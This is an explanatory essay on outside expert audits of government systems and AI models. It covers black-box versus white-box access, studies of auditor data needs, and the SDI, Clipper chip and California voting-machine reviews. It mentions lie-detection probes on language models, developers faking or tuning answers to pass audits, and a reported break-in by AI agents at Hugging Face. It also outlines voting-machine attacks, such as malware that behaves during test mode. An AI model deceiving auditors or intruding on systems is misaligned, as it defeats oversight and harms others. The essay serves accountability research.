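# Can academic experts audit government and AI systems whose owners resist scrutiny?

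## What an outside audit needs, and what can make its findings binding

An outside audit is a check of a system by people who don't work for the organisation that runs it. Academic experts have attempted such audits since at least the 1980s, on missile defences, voting machines, electoral rolls, software that scores benefit claimants, social media platforms and, most recently, a few companies' AI models. The *deployer* is the state body or company that runs a system and decides who may examine it. Sometimes it invites the experts in, and sometimes it limits what they may see or refuses outright.

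In the strict sense, an *audit* is a systematic check of a system against a stated claim or standard, by people who can report an unfavourable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and divides the work into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. The claim or standard has to exist first. If a ministry has never said how accurate its software should be, experts can measure the error rate, but the ministry can always reply that the rate is acceptable.

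Disputes over outside audits are about whether the experts can learn enough to reach a sound conclusion and whether anyone must act on what they find. Experts may have the complete source code but report to a department that is free to ignore them, or they may testify before a court that can stop the system but have seen only its marketing material.

### Three channels, and what experts can learn uninvited

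Experts bring their findings to a deployer through three main channels. An *open letter* is a public statement that specialists sign and address to a government or company. An *independent expert review* is an examination by specialists who do not work for the deployer, with or without its consent. An *advisory panel* is a standing or temporary group of experts appointed to give advice, which the recipient may decline.

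An open letter usually relies on a published design, such as a draft law, a tender document or a technical paper. Signatories can use the design to argue, before anyone has built the system, that it will not do what its promoters claim. This argument is strongest when it depends on arithmetic, but it cannot show how a finished system behaves. A long list of signatures shows how widely specialists share a view, but it adds no evidence that the view is correct.

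Reviewers working without consent can go further. They can test a system's outputs if the public can use it, rebuild all or part of it from public data, and obtain documents through legal channels or leaks. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) collects several examples. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to obtain individual records, with scores, from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Koulish and Evans used court orders to get comparable records on a risk tool used by the US immigration enforcement agency. However, the deployer can challenge data obtained without its consent. The company behind COMPAS and some academics disputed ProPublica's analysis, and *Access Denied* attributes such disputes largely to the auditors' limited access. Outsiders can also seldom tell whether a set of leaked documents is complete or current.

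The deployer may listen to an advisory panel, but without the deployer's help the panel knows no more than the signatories of a letter, apart from what the appointing body tells it in briefings. That body normally also sets the *scope*, the list of parts and questions that reviewers may examine. A narrow scope can undo the benefit of generous access. For example, reviewers who may read every line of a vote-counting program, but may not ask who can install updates on the machines, could approve the code and miss the easiest way to change a result.

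### Black-box and white-box access

*Black-box access* means only being able to send a system inputs and see its outputs. *White-box access* means being able to inspect its code, training data or model parameters (the numbers an AI model acquires in training). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses narrower categories. It reserves "white-box" for full access to the model itself, including the ability to train it further, and calls partial access to the model's workings "grey-box". Access to code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests is "outside-the-box". The distinction matters for AI companies because they could open a model to inspection and still withhold the record of how they made it.

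Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system being audited and works regardless of the technology inside. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that such access is useful, but they argue that an AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, that auditors cannot tell from outputs alone whether a model or a filter placed in front of it produced a result, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them.

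If an auditor runs *n* independent tests and finds no failures, the system could still plausibly fail in up to about 3/*n* of cases. This assumes that the tests are drawn from the same mix of cases that the system handles in use. A system that fails in a fraction *p* of cases has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing every test. By convention, a failure rate counts as plausible if that chance is at least 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

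If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The auditor cannot rule out a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases, because a system with that fault would still pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time. Ruling it out with the same confidence takes roughly 3,000 tests without a failure. In a system that makes ten million decisions a year, a fault of that size means 10,000 wrong decisions.

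The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A fault triggered only by a particular date or secret input may never appear in random testing, though someone reading the code might spot it. But a single reproducible failure refutes a claim that the system never fails. Black-box testing is therefore much better at showing that a system is broken than that it is sound.

A low error rate can also mislead when a system looks for something rare. Suppose a tax office screens 100,000 returns, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software flags 900 of the fraudulent returns and 5% of the 99,000 honest ones, or 4,950. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged returns are fraudulent, so the software's *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is about 15%. The office can truthfully say that its software classifies 95% of returns correctly, even though about 85 of every 100 taxpayers it flags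 have done nothing wrong. If only 100 returns were fraudulent and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall below 2%.

Experts can do this calculation without any access if they have the error rates the deployer advertises and a fair estimate of how rare the target is. To measure precision in practice, they must know how the flagged cases turned out, and often only the deployer has those records.

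### How much access is enough

Auditors and companies tend to argue mainly about access to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked whether two other resources could substitute for access: data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts an auditor has, and compute, meaning the size of the auditor's own analytical model. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which they retrained at each combination of access, data and compute to measure its performance.

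One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The test covered 1,650 small classifiers, with 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs.

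The picture changed when the simulated developer cheated. In this task, which used another 1,500 classifiers, the developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the response to a different input. A probe that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and no amount of data or compute improved on that. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. For an audit of an unwilling deployer this may be the most important result in the paper. Cen and Alur had written that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the answers come from the real system. (Cen is an author of both papers.)

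In the last task, probes had to detect lies by four openly available language models. They averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers. With access to one internal layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing. However, the probes generalized poorly to other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but 0.67 on others. This matters because a real auditor does not know beforehand what kind of deception to expect.

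These figures should not be used as legal thresholds, because the classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny, with five input variables each, and the paper's charts of the trade-offs show the best of 64 runs. The study does support a kind of bargaining, in which a deployer that will not open its model for a fairness audit could offer many more queries instead. If the deployer is suspected of faking its answers, more queries are a poor substitute for opening the model.

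In an Oxford Internet Institute study, Zaccour and colleagues assumed that the deployer hands over data and tested how poor that data can get before the auditor draws the wrong conclusion. They trained models on two public datasets, one of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and one of 221,702 low-income people in New York State. A simulated auditor then looked for racial disparities over 100 random splits of each dataset. The auditor received either group totals only, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without them. In the last case, the auditor had to rebuild the model first.

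Group totals stayed reliable after the researchers added random noise to protect individuals, a technique called differential privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. Individual records were less reliable. In one test the parole model was biased against Black parolees by 7 percentage points, yet more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, showed bias against White parolees. On the New York data, removing two or three of the less important variables made the results unreliable. An auditor who had to rebuild the parole model needed about 160% more data to come close to the original result. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, did worst. One well-known generator produced data in which the groups looked equal whether or not they were.

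In their plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher argue that poor data mostly hides disparities, so auditors should take seriously any disparity they still find. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but in their own experiments, a model that treated both groups alike could look biased when values were missing only for the disadvantaged group.

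Even experts with good access may depend on someone else's computers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that covers four things: power (who designs the test, and who controls the computers, data, funding and model access it needs), the terms of access, whether the test suits its purpose, and independence (the ability to choose, run, publish and repeat an evaluation without anyone's permission). They applied it to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint testing exercises by a network of government AI safety institutes. Only two of the twelve projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their own resources. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure never got beyond partial independence.

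In a joint exercise in July 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but nothing in the published record indicates that it ran a model itself. Canada's role across the exercises was similar, so national wealth does not explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues concede that the link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, and that public documents may be incomplete. Their framework is still useful for asking whether the experts in any review could repeat their test the next year if the deployer stopped cooperating.

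### Why deployers refuse

*Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that commenters told NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, that lack of access to a system's components is one of the chief barriers to AI accountability. The agency nevertheless made access subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security, and there are often good reasons for those protections.

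Security is the plainest reason for secrecy, because a public list of weaknesses helps attackers. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, accept that AI companies have reason to withhold details of how someone might use a model to make weapons. Trade secrets are at risk even under black-box access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train cheaper imitations. Privacy matters most in public services, whose records describe patients, prisoners or claimants who never agreed to take part in research. Disclosure can also help people game a system, since a fraudster who learns which signals raise a risk score will avoid them. That is a strong argument for withholding signals that people can change at will, but not for withholding age or place of birth.

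These are better reasons to limit publication than to exclude all reviewers. Financial auditors routinely see company secrets. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements that let auditors run any analysis on a model but not copy it, and others that rely on secure rooms or legal duties of confidentiality. They also report that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Safeguards also have drawbacks. Synthetic data may protect individuals but hide the problems an audit is meant to find, and if a reviewer is sworn to secrecy, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the system.

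### Five routes from a finding to a change

A deployer can ignore even a sound finding unless someone has the power to make it act. Such a power is a *binding route*, and someone other than the experts usually holds it. The five main routes differ a good deal in what they can compel a deployer to do.

**Certification or purchasing power.** An authority that licenses a system can withdraw the licence, and a large customer can refuse to buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, and that a new body, whose standards would need government approval, supervise the auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. Delay then hurts the supplier, which earns nothing until its system passes. This approach is weakest where a state body builds, approves and uses its own system.

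**Court rulings.** A judge can order a deployer to stop using a system. A judge can also order it to produce records, which is how Koulish and Evans obtained theirs. But a legal challenge can end a system's use without making its records public. After a challenge in 2020, the British government dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications, which was biased against certain nationalities. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the government never released any further information about the algorithm, so outsiders could not establish exactly what it had done.

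Legislation can require audits on a fixed schedule, even when no one has complained. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, give data to researchers vetted by the authorities, and justify any refusal. But a law that requires an audit doesn't necessarily require the owner to fix the faults it finds, so its effect depends largely on whether it penalizes owners for leaving faults in place or only for skipping the audit.

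**Contracts that guarantee publication** compel only disclosure, but that is enough to stop a deployer from burying a report. The public rarely sees the terms. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks before release, says it has published its own reports independently of the developers and plans to continue. A contract can also give the deployer a *redaction right*, the power to remove material before publication. OpenAI held such a right over the outside investigation of its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Goyal and colleagues report that it covered any non-public information. Researchers with no contract risk lawsuits and account bans, so a 2024 open letter called for a *safe harbour*, a promise by AI companies not to sue or ban good-faith testers.

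**Public or political pressure** places no legal duty on anyone. It works through voters, customers, staff and the press, and it is the only route that an open letter opens by itself. It probably works best while a decision is still pending, because a legislature can drop a clause from a bill far more easily than a ministry can dismantle a system already in use. Pressure is less likely to succeed once a system is running, since people without access to it may be unable to prove harm until the harm is too widespread to overlook.

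## Secret government programmes: missile defence and the Clipper chip

In the 1980s and 1990s outside experts examined two classified American programmes. The *Strategic Defense Initiative* (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", was a plan to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. President Reagan called for it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and a Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran it. The Clinton administration announced the *Clipper chip* in April 1993. It was designed to encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen in.

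### Software that nobody could test

In May 1985 SDIO asked David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computers that would direct a missile battle. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the panel paid $1,000 a day and that its job was to recommend research that would solve the programme's computing problems. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and still advised the Navy. He attended the first meeting, thought the problem over and resigned on 28 June. He told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general.

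Parnas (1985) gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In an analog device, a small change in conditions produces a small change in behaviour, so engineers can use mathematics and a reasonable number of tests to rule out surprises. But software has far too many possible states to test them all, and it lacks the repetitive structure that lets engineers check a computer chip piece by piece. Programmers therefore come to trust a large program by running it in realistic conditions and repairing what breaks. Parnas mentions programmers who travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to make repairs, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

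SDI could not go through that process. Only a nuclear attack would test the whole system realistically, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys without reliable knowledge of either, because the Soviet Union could change both. It would also have to run on whatever part of its network survived the attack. Parnas needed to show only that nobody could have good grounds for believing the software would work, because a country that could not rely on its missile defence would have to keep its nuclear weapons.

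Parnas's argument relied on no secret information, since it followed from what Reagan had asked for. The computer scientist John McCarthy objected in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex program. That is true, but Parnas's case was largely practical. Mathematical proofs of correctness could not yet handle even small software systems. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and SDI's specification would have had to include guesses about enemy missiles.

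The panel continued without Parnas and reached the opposite conclusion. In *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), the Eastport Study Group judged the necessary computers and battle-management software to be feasible. SDIO had asked the group to devise a computing "response" to the problem and a research programme to carry it out. That assignment left little room to answer that no adequate response existed, and Parnas could give that answer freely only after he had left. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that he repeated it to a congressional committee in December 1985.

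Congress later got a second opinion from its own advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment. After almost two years of study, the office concluded in 1988 that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used against a real attack. The office also doubted that anyone could produce the software in the foreseeable future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*.

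From 1985 onwards, thousands of academic scientists and engineers signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. Signatories gave up possible research grants, so the pledge went further than an ordinary open letter. However, it could not test any part of the design, and SDIO could still turn to weapons laboratories and defence contractors. Signing also meant taking a public position on the programme, which made signatories awkward choices for a technical review that both sides had to trust.

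### The physicists' study of beam weapons

The American Physical Society (APS), the largest association of physicists in the United States, asked for access instead. Its governing council authorized a study of *directed-energy weapons* (lasers and particle beams) in November 1983. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* reports that Richard DeLauer, a senior Pentagon official, endorsed the idea within weeks, and that Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, had also promised to cooperate by June 1985. DeLauer wrote that an impartial study could help unite scientific opinion behind the president's aims.

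The study group had 17 members. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, a Nobel laureate in laser physics, chaired it with Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. Other members came from Columbia, Cornell and Caltech, but also from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the US Military Academy and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. A separate committee of six senior physicists reviewed the work. Private sources paid for all of the work. This mix of members made it hard for the programme's supporters to dismiss the group as academic opponents, although some tried.

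Members received classified briefings and extensive help from government agencies, national laboratories and contractors. In return, they agreed to submit their report to the Defense Department for review before publication, according to *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, Yoo's article in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*.

The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* compared what each type of weapon had achieved with what missile defence would require. Its figures for four kinds of laser illustrate the gaps.

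| Laser | Best performance the study cites | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | more than 200 kilowatts | at least 100 times |
| Atomic iodine | 5 kilowatts | at least 100,000 times |
| Excimer (krypton fluoride) | about 10 kilojoules per pulse | at least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron, at a wavelength of 1 micrometre | about 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |

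The supporting equipment had similar problems. Perhaps a hundred or more space platforms would each need a nuclear reactor just to stay in working order. An electrically powered beam weapon would draw about a gigawatt while firing and burn more than five tons of fuel a minute. Decoys made the task harder. The Soviet Union could launch half a million or more warheads and decoys, so a first layer of defence that stopped 80% of them would leave at least 100,000 for the next layer to sort and track.

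The study found too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and estimated that even an informed decision would take "a decade or more" of intensive research. One member of the group, Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, disagreed with that estimate. He told the *Albuquerque Tribune* that a single figure was a great overgeneralization, because some components were much more mature than others. He also stressed that the group had found no law of physics that ruled the weapons out.

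### Six and a half months of security review

The group sent SDIO a typescript of more than 800 pages on 25 September 1986, believing it contained nothing secret. In December SDIO replied that it considered about half the text classified. The two sides went through the report paragraph by paragraph just before Christmas, and members replaced sensitive passages with their own calculations or with references to published work. At the end of January an SDIO official announced that release was probably a couple of weeks away. Instead, the report went to the State and Energy departments, the three armed services and the office of Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary.

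On 21 March Patel received a version with cuts that the group found unacceptable. After negotiations the Pentagon restored some of the material and cleared the report on 10 April. The APS published it on 23 April 1987. The Society had hoped to publish in the autumn of 1985, so the security review explains only part of the delay.

Anonymous panel members told Yoo that Weinberger's office was holding the report back while Congress debated SDI's budget. An SDI spokesman denied this. Another panel member told *Physics Today* that the delay arose because few officials wanted to read 800 pages. None of these accounts establishes the motive. In all of them, people inside SDIO pushed for release, so the programme office was probably not the main obstacle. The APS review committee described the final deletions as small but significant, and said they included details of how an attacker could defeat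 the defences.

The classification review also introduced an error into the report. According to Physics Today (1987), the group's draft gave the correct power for chemical lasers, but SDIO changed the figure. After a trade magazine printed the correct one, SDIO let the group write that such lasers had exceeded one megawatt. The group corrected the relevant chapter but forgot the summary, which still said 200 kilowatts. With the right figure, the shortfall in the first row of the table would have been a factor of about 20 instead of 100, though Patel maintained that the lasers would have problems at higher powers anyway.

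Critics found the mismatch within weeks. Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, physicists at the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, presented it to House Republicans as evidence that the summary exaggerated the difficulties. Neither the physicists nor the Republicans seem to have mentioned where the wrong number came from.

### The programme's reply and the vote in Congress

SDIO welcomed the study in public. It praised the technical chapters as objective but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also argued that the report was out of date, because some technologies had improved by several orders of magnitude since the group collected its data. For example, researchers had cut the wavelength of a free-electron laser by a factor of 800, and had built a continuous ion source for particle beams that produced 50% more current than required. These were real advances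 in particular components, but they did not show that any complete weapon was close to the performance it needed.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a collection of reactions, added the better objection that the body of the Society's report contained no analysis to support the estimate of a decade or more. Avizonis had said much the same. Readers can check the report's figures for power and energy against published measurements, but the estimate is best read as the judgement of well-informed people.

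Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, went much further. He told the same House Republicans that the study was "not worthy of serious consideration" and that its errors, some of them a hundredfold, all made missile defence look harder than it was. The largest alleged error was doubtful. Canavan had put the report's own numbers into one of its formulas and calculated that an excimer laser needed 160 times less power than the report claimed. Patel answered that the formula described damage from X-rays, not excimer lasers, but admitted that the section should have said so. Canavan rejected the charge of political bias and blamed the panel's mathematics.

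On 24 April, the day after the study was published, the APS council issued its own statement opposing any early commitment to deploying SDI components. The statement covered all of SDI, while the study had covered only beam weapons. SDIO pointed out that the statement went beyond the study and that several members of the study group had not been consulted. The council had openly said that its statement was separate and broader, but the two documents appeared so close together that critics could treat a technical finding and a policy position as the same thing.

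The following month, the House voted 219 to 199 to cut SDI's request from $5.8 billion to $3.1 billion and 301 to 122 against early deployment of space-based interceptors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Halve ‘Star Wars’ Funds*. The programme ended up with $3.9 billion for the 1988 fiscal year.

The physicists' study made no visible difference to the size of the budget cut. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reported that Congress granted $3.5 billion of the $4.8 billion requested for 1987, a cut of 27% that was settled before the study came out. It put the 1988 request at $5.4 billion, slightly below the newspaper's figure, so the cut to $3.9 billion was 28%. Party mattered more, as 199 of the 219 votes for the House cut came from Democrats. Members of a Senate committee had already cited tight budgets and doubts about feasibility when they reduced the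 programme's funds in June 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

The study may have had more influence on how the money was spent. It warned against pushing immature technology into engineering, and in 1988 congressional negotiators demanded that much of SDI's budget go to long-term research instead of near-term weapons. But the Office of Technology Assessment had by then published its own doubts, and cost was a growing concern. *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990), from Congress's audit office, GAO, reported SDIO's estimate that it needed another $87 billion to develop and deploy just the first phase. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and two years later the Clinton administration ended SDI in its original form. The physicists probably strengthened the case of legislators who already had doubts, but there is no good evidence that they won over a majority.

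### How Clipper was supposed to work

The Clipper chip relied on *key escrow*, an arrangement in which someone other than the users keeps a copy of the key to their encrypted messages. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government would split this key into two parts and give each part to a different agency, so that neither could use the key alone. Every call would also use a temporary *session key* to scramble the conversation.

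At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the *law enforcement access field*. It contained the session key, encrypted under the chip's permanent key, together with the chip's identification number. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would read the number, obtain the two parts of the permanent key from the agencies, and use them to recover the session key. They could then decrypt the call without breaking the cipher, however strong it was, as Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

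The cipher, SKIPJACK, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which kept it secret partly because anybody who knew the design could build a device that used the cipher without a working access field. Buyers therefore had to take the cipher's strength on trust, so the president offered outside experts access to "the confidential details of the algorithm". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, invited eleven people, six of whom declined.

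The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Denning was the only one employed by a university. Maher was working on an AT&T telephone device that would use the chip, so his employer had a stake in the result.

### What the five reviewers examined

The reviewers had very good access to the cipher. At a meeting in June 1993, its designer explained to them every feature and the reasons for it. They met again in July and published their report, *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), on 28 July, just over five weeks after starting.

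In their interim report, the reviewers found no significant risk that anyone would break SKIPJACK in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. They compared it with DES, the standard civilian cipher of the time. DES keys have 56 bits and SKIPJACK keys have 80, so SKIPJACK has 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, then after 24 halvings, or 36 years, trying every SKIPJACK key would cost as much as trying every DES key did in 1993. This is reassuring only to someone who thinks that DES was safe in 1993, as the reviewers did because nobody had yet demonstrated a way to break it.

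They also found no significant risk of a shortcut that would avoid trying every key. This conclusion depended much more on the NSA. The reviewers acknowledged that they lacked the time to evaluate the cipher on the agency's scale, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested it. They also ran some tests of their own on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA staff. Finally, they concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret.

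Independent cryptographers could not check any of this until the government published SKIPJACK on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* that in their first week of work they had broken a version with 3 of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (a simple way of combining bits) removed. They had not broken the full cipher, so the five reviewers had so far been right on the question they had answered.

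Brickell and colleagues had not answered whether the escrow system was safe and would do its job, which was the public's main worry. They acknowledged that the security of a call depended on every part of the system, including the access field, the storage of the keys and the chip's resistance to tampering. They had looked into these parts and received NSA briefings on some of them. But the government was still designing the escrow system, so they published their verdict on the cipher alone and left their assessment of the whole system to a later final report. The administration thus had a favourable review by outside experts before anyone outside government had publicly assessed the most disputed part of the plan.

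### The weakness outside the report's scope

Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in that part the following year. He was testing a prototype of a related government encryption card and did not need to know how SKIPJACK worked. His draft paper of May 1994 showed that a user could defeat the access field. As The New York Times (1994) explained, the flaw allowed two people to hold an encrypted conversation that the police could not unscramble, though it did not help an eavesdropper break into one. The two people would have a strong NSA cipher, and the government would lose the access the scheme was meant to provide.

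AT&T argued that the finding applied less to telephones than to the card Blaze had tested, because telephone users had no direct access to the field. NIST (1994) replied on 2 June that the scheme still met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. That would be true for people who used the chip as intended, but the criminals the police most wanted to hear would have had the strongest reason to tamper with it.

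Blaze's result did not contradict the SKIPJACK review, because the flaw he found was not in the cipher. The five reviewers had complete access to one component, while Blaze had a working device and could investigate whatever he liked about it, which mattered more than a security clearance. Nothing in the interim report suggests that officials tried to keep the reviewers away from the access field. Officials had no need to, because the president had invited the reviewers to examine only the cipher and the rest of the system was unfinished.

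The APS, by contrast, had written its own scope into a grant proposal to private foundations, so it could ask whether beam weapons were feasible at all, which Parnas's panel had no mandate to ask. But the scope it chose left out software, cost and weapons that destroy missiles by collision, and SDIO moved its short-term plans towards collision weapons during the study. When the report appeared, it dealt mostly with weapons that the programme had postponed. A deployer that knows its own plans can choose a timely question more easily than an outsider can, but it also has more reason to choose a question with an answer that suits it.

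### Why Clipper failed

Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government eventually abandoned the scheme. The favourable review of the cipher's strength could not save it, because it gave buyers who disliked the government holding their keys no reason to change their minds. Blaze's finding undermined the case for Clipper inside government. *The New York Times* noted that the flaw could make the chip no more useful to the authorities than encryption already on the market, for which they held no keys.

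That market was probably the larger obstacle. The administration had said in 1993, in answers that the digital-rights group EFF republished, that it would not propose a law restricting other encryption, so private customers could choose products without escrow. Privacy groups and industry executives had objected to Clipper for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and those objections would have remained even if NIST had fixed it.

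## Voting systems in California and Switzerland

The reviewers of SDI and Clipper advised a government that had already committed to both programmes. In California in 2007, academics examined voting machines for an official who could ban the machines. Experts gained a similar position in Switzerland after 2019, when three outside researchers showed that someone running the country's internet voting system could alter votes and still produce a valid-looking proof of an honest count.

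### How California organised its review

Many American counties bought electronic voting equipment after Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002. They chose between machines that record votes directly in computer memory, usually through a touch screen, and optical scanners, which read paper ballots. California counties may use only voting systems that the secretary of state has approved, and the secretary must review approved systems periodically. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* cites both rules.

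Debra Bowen won that office in 2006 after promising to re-examine voting systems that the state had already approved. She published draft criteria in March 2007 and hired the University of California to do the review. *Questions persist about California vote system review* (Zambon, 2007) put the expected cost at $1.8 million, most of which the vendors would pay. Bowen had to decide by 3 August 2007, because a withdrawal of approval could affect only elections at least six months away and California's presidential primary was due on 5 February 2008.

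Counties were using eight systems when the review began. Vendors held back four because they expected no county to use them after 2007. Election Systems and Software (ES&S) failed to submit a fifth, InkaVote Plus, in time, although Los Angeles County planned to keep it. That left one system each from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, as Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reported.

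Forty-two researchers from around the country worked on California's review, according to Blaze (2007) in *California voting systems code review now released*. Matt Bishop of UC Davis ran the "red teams", which tried to break into working machines, and oversaw a group that tested whether the machines suited voters with disabilities and voters who needed another language. David Wagner of UC Berkeley ran the source code and document teams. The document reviewers read manuals, the state's certification files and reports from laboratories that had tested the systems earlier, according to the California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review*.

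The source code teams had white-box access but little time to use it. Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, led the eight people who read Sequoia's code. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes a locked room at Berkeley with an alarm, a safe and computers not connected to the internet. The code arrived on 7 June, and the team delivered its report and destroyed its copies on 20 July. Each member would have had to read about 2,300 lines every day to cover all of the more than 800,000 lines, so the team concentrated on the parts that mattered most for security. It warned that it was unlikely to find a deliberately hidden back door.

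### What the teams found

All three systems had serious weaknesses, and many of them were elementary. The worst allowed an attacker to infect a single machine with a virus that would spread through a whole county. Wagner, in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, sets out the steps for Diebold:

1. The attacker writes malicious data onto a voting machine's memory card.
2. On election night, officials load the card into a computer at county headquarters. The program that reads the card has faults that let the malicious data take over the computer.
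3. Before the next election, officials use that computer to prepare new cards, which infect every polling-place machine in the county.

*Risks of e-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007) reports that a voter could start such an infection on some of the systems in under a minute while casting a ballot.

The cryptography was also weak. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold", and Sequoia's password encryption consisted of adding three letters to the end. Sequoia also built permanent secret keys into its products. The keys were apparently the same everywhere, so anyone who obtained a machine in another state could extract the keys that protected Californian elections. Hart's voting machines accepted new software from a county computer without checking that the request was genuine. Diebold's touch-screen machines stored votes in the order people cast them, with timestamps, so anyone who had noted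 the order of voters could work out how each had voted.

The attack on Sequoia showed why ordinary pre-election testing offered limited protection. In *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues found that officials had to switch the machine into a special test mode. They wrote malicious software that detected this mode, so it could count correctly during the test and change votes on election day. They also found a command for changing a counter that Sequoia's representatives had described as tamper-proof.

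The consultancy Pacific Design Engineering had already reviewed Sequoia's machines for Alameda County in 2006. It noticed some of the same weaknesses, including the fixed keys, but called the system "inherently secure" because it expected the county's procedures to make up for them.

Blaze wrote that he could not explain how any of the systems had passed certification. Bishop and Wagner blamed federal testing, which had repeatedly failed to detect the flaws. The standards were probably at fault too, since Sequoia defended its fixed keys by pointing out that federal standards allowed them.

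### The argument over unrealistic access

The state released the attack teams' reports first and held a public hearing on 30 July. At the hearing, Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) objected that the testers had "unfettered access to the machines and software over several weeks". The company argued that in a real election, officials would seal the machines, watch them on camera and test them in advance. It compared the exercise to attacking a bank vault after removing the branch's front door, guard, staff and alarm. Sequoia wanted the teams to attack a simulated county with its usual procedures in place. It also argued that the paper record each machine printed for the voter to check would expose any tampering.

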